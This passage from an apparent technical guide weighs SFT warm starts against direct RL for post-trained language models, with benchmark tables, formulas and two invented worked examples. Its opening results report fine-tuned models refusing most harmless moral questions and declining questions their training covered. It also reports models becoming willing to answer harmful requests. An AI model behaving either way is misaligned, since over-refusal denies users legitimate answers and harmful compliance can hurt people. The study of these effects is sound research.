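| Refused simple moral questions (%) | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Declined questions about recent events (%) | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

Telling the SFT models not to write toxic text lowered their toxicity by only one point, compared with about four for the instruct models. The s1.1 series became too willing to help with harmful requests, but it also refused most of a set of harmless moral questions.

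The recent events all happened after the models' training data ended, so declining to answer was the honest response. The SFT models declined more often than before, but they also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which their training data did cover. They seem to no longer distinguish events covered by their training data from later ones. The RL and distilled models instead guessed more often than the instruct models.

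In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (August 2026), Choi tested whether SFT makes a model less dependent on the exact wording of an instruction, and found a benefit. Choi fine-tuned post-trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 examples of judging whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, then tested them on ten new paraphrases of the instruction. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the model's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the ten paraphrases.

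| Model | Before SFT | SFT with a short instruction | SFT with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the 8B model, neither version's change is statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between the two versions is, so the wording of the training instruction can matter. The difference was in the same direction in Gemma-2-9B but was not reliable, and it was not in that direction in Mistral-7B. The scoring method also affected the result. On a product-search task, the 8B model became more sensitive after SFT when it wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels.

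Lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows instructions better, because all ten paraphrases ask for the same judgement. A model that ignored the instruction and always judged relevance would have a sensitivity of zero. Choi's results show that SFT can make a small model more dependable on the task it was trained for, but not whether the model would still follow an instruction to do something else.

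### Remedies and their cost

The best-supported remedy is to add a few safety examples to the SFT data. Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B with 50 extra examples, each reasoning about a request with reference to a safety policy. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on GPQA-Diamond or MATH-500. On a harder set of requests that use tricks to get past refusals, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. The same recipe cut a Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 81.7% to 8.1%, and using all 1,000 available safety examples lowered it only to 7.8%.

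These tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the extra examples also made the model refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the trade-off into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term trains refusals of harmful requests and the second trains ordinary answers. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful, so a developer needs to test both kinds of request. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. It uses a language model to recognise refusals, because searching for stock phrases misses some refusals after fine-tuning and would exaggerate the drop in refusals.

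A penalty on distance from the starting model is a less certain way to preserve refusals. The IBM researchers' penalty protected average scores on general benchmarks, but those averages are weak evidence about refusals, and a strong penalty reduced performance on the new task. The penalty also doesn't seem to be what protects models during RL. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed it from GRPO and found about the same forgetting in nearly every case. Fresh on-policy data mattered more. When they had Qwen2.5 instruct models write new training responses at the start of each pass, SFT matched its usual accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting, though this required another round of generation for every pass. Their forgetting average includes two safety tests, but they don't report a separate score for refusals.

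Other methods protect a behaviour more directly. *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal structure that produces refusals, and kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did while staying competitive on GSM8K. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety RL so that its effects better survive later SFT, which helps only the developer who trains the checkpoint. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) addresses a different problem, where SFT on ordinary answers stops a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning. Leaving selected tokens out of the training loss greatly reduced this problem without new reasoning traces from a teacher.

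Safety examples are the easiest of these to add to a warm start, since 50 of them made up less than 5% of Yong and Bach's training set. But Yong and Bach stopped after SFT, so it is unknown whether so few examples would still protect the model after a long RL run that never rewards refusals.

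## Deciding for a given model, and when to skip SFT

If a checkpoint is already post-trained, direct RL is the better default for a new RL task. An SFT warm start mainly helps when the model lacks a strategy the task depends on, and it can weaken abilities that the RL reward doesn't measure. A developer can usually check for such a strategy by sampling from the checkpoint before training.

### What to measure before training

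A team can test the model by sampling 64 responses to each of about 200 prompts from the RL training set, with the same instructions, tools, temperature and scoring program as the planned run. The number of prompts is a judgement, but the temperature matters. Aphale and Liu point out that a test at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, is a poor guide to the varied samples RL learns from.

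These samples give the share of outputs the scoring program can read, pass@1, pass@64 and the average policy entropy. The success rate for each prompt is also worth keeping, because a few easy prompts can raise the average even when many others are impossible. If the task needs a particular behavior, such as running code and revising the result, it helps to count how often that behavior appears and check whether responses with it succeed more often than the rest. If they don't, RL will discourage the behavior.

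A reward of zero may come from a fault in the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide built around RL runs that failed on small budgets, lists three things to check first: whether rewards vary within groups, whether the program extracts answers correctly, and the format reward. Reading some of the rejected responses is also worthwhile.

How rare is too rare depends on the length of the run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with tiny language models trained from scratch on a text puzzle. The models had to learn to switch tools after the usual one kept failing. Before RL, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched and won:

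$$E = \sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^G\right]$$

The sum covers every group in the run, $G$ is the group size, and $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at group $i$'s problem uses the new behavior and succeeds. One in ten runs learned to switch when $E$ was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. If $q_i$ is 0.1% for every group and each group has eight attempts, $E$ is 102 for a run with 12,800 groups and 8 for a run with 1,000.

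These figures apply to one puzzle and to models with at most 85 million parameters and no post-training. Even there, lowering the learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. Long reasoning may need many more, since Clay and colleagues' model stalled on a mathematics problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time.

The table gives readings that favor skipping SFT, for RL with groups of eight.

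| Measurement | Favors skipping SFT | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the scoring program can read | At least 80% | Judgement |
| Prompts with both successes and failures in 64 attempts | At least half | Judgement |
| Average success rate on those prompts | Above 8.3% | Calculation |
| Expected groups where the needed behavior succeeds | Above 80 | Experiments on tiny models |
| Entropy, averaged over whole responses | 0.3 to 1 | One developer's experience |
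| Best teacher's lead on the same prompts | Under 10 points | Judgement |

The 8.3% comes from Aphale and Liu's calculation of when half of all groups provide no signal. It rises to 15.9% for groups of four and falls to 4.2% for groups of 16. The entropy range comes from Together AI's work on DeepSWE. It isn't comparable to Aphale and Liu's cutoff of 0.18, because they measured entropy only at the first token and set the cutoff on one base coding model.

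### When to skip SFT

It is better to skip SFT if the model's outputs are mostly valid, it succeeds at least some of the time on most prompts, and no available teacher is both clearly better at this kind of task and close to the model's own style. A single bad reading in the table doesn't justify SFT, because bad formatting and overly hard problems have simpler fixes.

After a preliminary study of SFT, Salesforce ran RL directly on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a post-trained model, to improve its use of business software (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Salesforce Koa*). The share of customer-management tasks it completed rose from 79% to 87%. The test has only 97 tasks, so chance could explain part of the gain. The results table also has no model trained with SFT before RL for comparison.

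Sometimes a developer should skip RL instead. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six post-trained Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three tool-calling datasets. When the test problems came from the same dataset as the training data, SFT alone was best in 15 of 18 comparisons, direct RL in two, and SFT then RL in one. When they came from a different dataset, direct RL was best in 29 of 54 comparisons, SFT alone in 19, and SFT then RL in six, but direct RL beat SFT alone by less than one point on average. SFT then RL used half the examples for each stage, which may have lowered its scores. Still, if correct demonstrations cover the calls a model will make, SFT alone may be enough.

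### Substitutes for a warm start

If the model can do the task but its outputs are malformed, the easiest remedy is a clearer prompt with an example. The next easiest is a reward for valid formatting. Laskar and colleagues based 20% of the reward on valid formatting, 30% on choosing the right tool and 50% on correct arguments.

Suppose all eight responses in a group have wrong answers, but three are correctly formatted. A reward for correctness alone gives no signal. Adding a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting makes the mean 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.097, so each correctly formatted response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small format reward has a strong effect when nothing else separates the responses. Chen, Niu and colleagues instead gave a fixed negative advantage to the tokens that made a tool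 call malformed.

A format reward can't help if the model never produces the format, as with the new special tokens in InftyThink+. In that case, the simplest solution is a few SFT examples. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes using SFT only to teach the model reasoning and answer tags that it did not produce reliably. A post-trained model that sometimes writes such tags could probably learn them from a reward.

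When the problems are too hard for the model, easier ones can replace demonstrations. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a post-trained model, a path-finding puzzle that it never solved. Each puzzle had ten branches of ten nodes, and only one branch led to the target. The model's success rate stayed at zero under ordinary RL. It also stayed at zero under two methods that reward useful intermediate steps, because they score a step by whether attempts continuing from it succeed, and almost none did. A method meant to make the model's attempts more varied also failed.

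The researchers then made half of the training set easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes. The model learned to solve the hard puzzles too, with no demonstrations and no change to the RL method. Puzzles that were easier still did not help. With two branches, the model learned to check only two, and with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Mixing all the difficulty levels worked, so a developer doesn't need to guess which one is right. This evidence covers one small model and one puzzle, but Together AI had a similar experience with DeepSWE. On two other collections of coding tasks, all attempts at a task often failed, and the developers say their final dataset progressed better from easy to hard.

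A longer run, or the same number of attempts split into smaller groups over more problems, may also be enough. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle, only one of ten runs succeeded with 400 problems and groups of 256 attempts. With the same total number of attempts in groups of 4 or 16, spread over more problems, nine of ten succeeded. When each of the 400 problems was shown eight times, still in groups of 256, all ten runs succeeded. Continuing a run that hadn't yet learned the behavior worked better than using the same compute for restarts.

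### Running a short warm start

A warm start makes sense when the needed behavior almost never appears, these substitutes don't fix the problem, and a teacher can demonstrate the behavior. A few thousand correct examples is a reasonable start, since ASTER used 4,000 and MEMENTO about 6,000. These examples should all show the missing behavior but vary in their problems and length. The training set can also include about 50 safety examples like Yong and Bach's, along with some of the student's own ordinary responses. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that including such responses helps preserve the student's abilities.

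Joshi and colleagues propose a way to choose the training settings with few training runs. They start with a small batch and a mid-range learning rate. If the average score on older abilities falls by more than two points, they try a lower rate; otherwise they try a higher one. They keep narrowing the range, pick the run with the best combined change in old and new scores, and check whether a larger batch improves it. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third. The researchers chose the two-point limit, and a developer who cares more about older abilities could set a stricter one.

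They found that three tests of older abilities (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same settings as their full set of nine. MMLU alone would be a poor check, because multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable even when the model had become much worse at writing code, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The training loss and the distance the weights moved were not useful warning signs either.

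A low learning rate is a good starting point for tool calls and short answers, but this is less clear for long reasoning. After one pass over long mathematics solutions, the IF-Eval score of Ren and colleagues' base model fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at their usual rate, and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. With long solutions, a developer should try several rates and expect to need more training.

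For most warm starts, one or two passes over the data is a sensible first attempt, with training stopped once held-out loss stops falling. It usually works best to leave most of the budget for RL. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, with 20,000 protein-function examples, using 4,000 for SFT gave an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for 8,000 and 0.77 for RL alone. These were specialized biology models, so the gain from SFT could be much smaller for a model that already does well at its task.

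It helps to save several checkpoints during SFT. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding those with both a low score and a high validation loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Before RL, the chosen checkpoint is worth comparing with the original model on pass@64, entropy and unrelated abilities. As ASTER showed, a lower pass@1 isn't enough reason to reject the checkpoint.

RL may still need to stop early. Aphale and Liu suggest ending a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the compute in a 400-step run. But the rule is unreliable. In their own experiments, it flagged a checkpoint with 2.9 passes of SFT but missed the one with 3.8 passes, which did worse.

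### Testing both routes fairly

If the measurements are inconclusive, the developer can compare direct RL with SFT followed by RL, starting both from the same checkpoint. For handling the data, a good example is Laskar and colleagues, who removed near-duplicates before splitting it, used identical prompts for every method, scored training and test responses with the same program, and tested on other datasets. However, they did not equalize compute, and RL used far more per example than SFT.

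An equal-compute comparison of SFT followed by RL with direct RL must count more than training steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides an RL budget into generating responses, updating the model and evaluating rewards. The warm-start route should also count SFT, the runs used to tune it and the teacher's generation. Compute saved by skipping these should go to longer direct RL. Both routes need tuned settings, including the sampling temperature. The SFT software should also be checked against a second implementation.

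Comparing a single run of each route can easily mislead. Of 210 runs in one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine puzzle rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. If each route has a 50% chance of learning a behavior, a single run of each will produce an apparent winner half the time. Three runs per route is a reasonable minimum, and five is better if most runs learn either everything or nothing, though both numbers are judgements.

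The final test should use at least 500 held-out tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a score near 50%. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Running this test on a smaller model can save compute. Chen, Niu and colleagues developed their RL recipe on a model with about 30 billion parameters before using it on the larger one. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) finds that a range of good splits between SFT and RL carries over to larger models more reliably than the single best split. But a test on a small model may overestimate how much the larger model needs SFT, because stronger models often gain less from it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) likewise predicts that better pretraining increases the share of compute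 that should go to RL.

### Two illustrative cases

The numbers in both cases are invented. In the first, a developer wants a post-trained model with 32 billion parameters to write better database queries. The model attempts each of 200 training prompts 64 times.

| Prompts | Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 5% | 34% |
| 80 | 30% | 94% |
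| 40 | 60% | 98% |
| 16 | 100% | 0% |

Pass@1 is 33% and pass@64 is 88%. The scoring program can read 94% of the outputs, and entropy averages 0.45. The model tests its query before answering in 40% of its responses. Those responses succeed 45% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest, so RL should make testing more common. The best available teacher solves 38% of the same problems and comes from a different model family.

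This developer should skip SFT. About 64% of groups already provide a signal, and leaving out the 40 prompts that the model always or never solves raises that to 80%. The teacher's five-point lead is too small to justify the risk of training the model on an unfamiliar style.

In the second case, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters has to repair chip designs by running a simulator and revising its work. It writes valid tool calls 85% of the time and has an entropy of 0.5, so neither measure indicates a problem. But only 51 of its 12,800 attempts succeed, and pass@64 is 6%. It revises a design at least twice in only 38 attempts, of which four (11%) succeed, compared with 0.4% of the others.

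The planned RL run has 100 steps with 32 prompts each, or 3,200 groups of eight. If the four successes reflect the true rate and the chance is similar across prompts, about eight groups will contain a successful repair that used repeated revision. Four successes is a small sample, so the true number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20, still below 35. A clearer prompt doesn't change the rate. The available easier designs wouldn't teach the model to keep revising, because it fixes them in a single revision.

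A teacher from the same model family, with four times as many parameters, solves 35% of the problems. The developer collects 1,500 of its correct repairs, each with at least two revisions, and tries four SFT settings for two passes each. The best run produces a checkpoint that is ready for RL. The student now revises repeatedly in 60% of attempts, pass@1 rises to 9%, and pass@64 rises to 48%. Entropy is 0.35, and the average score on three tests of older abilities falls by 1.2 points. If the student's success rate is about the same on every problem it can solve, 39% of groups will now provide a signal.

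For a fair comparison, the developer should give direct RL as much extra compute as the other route uses before RL. By the approximation Limozin and colleagues used, and assuming responses of equal length, the four SFT runs and about 4,300 teacher attempts take as much compute as 52 RL steps. Direct RL should then run for 152 steps, raising its expected number of successful groups from 8 to about 12. If it still matches the warm-started model across several seeds, the estimate was too pessimistic, and the developer can drop the SFT stage.
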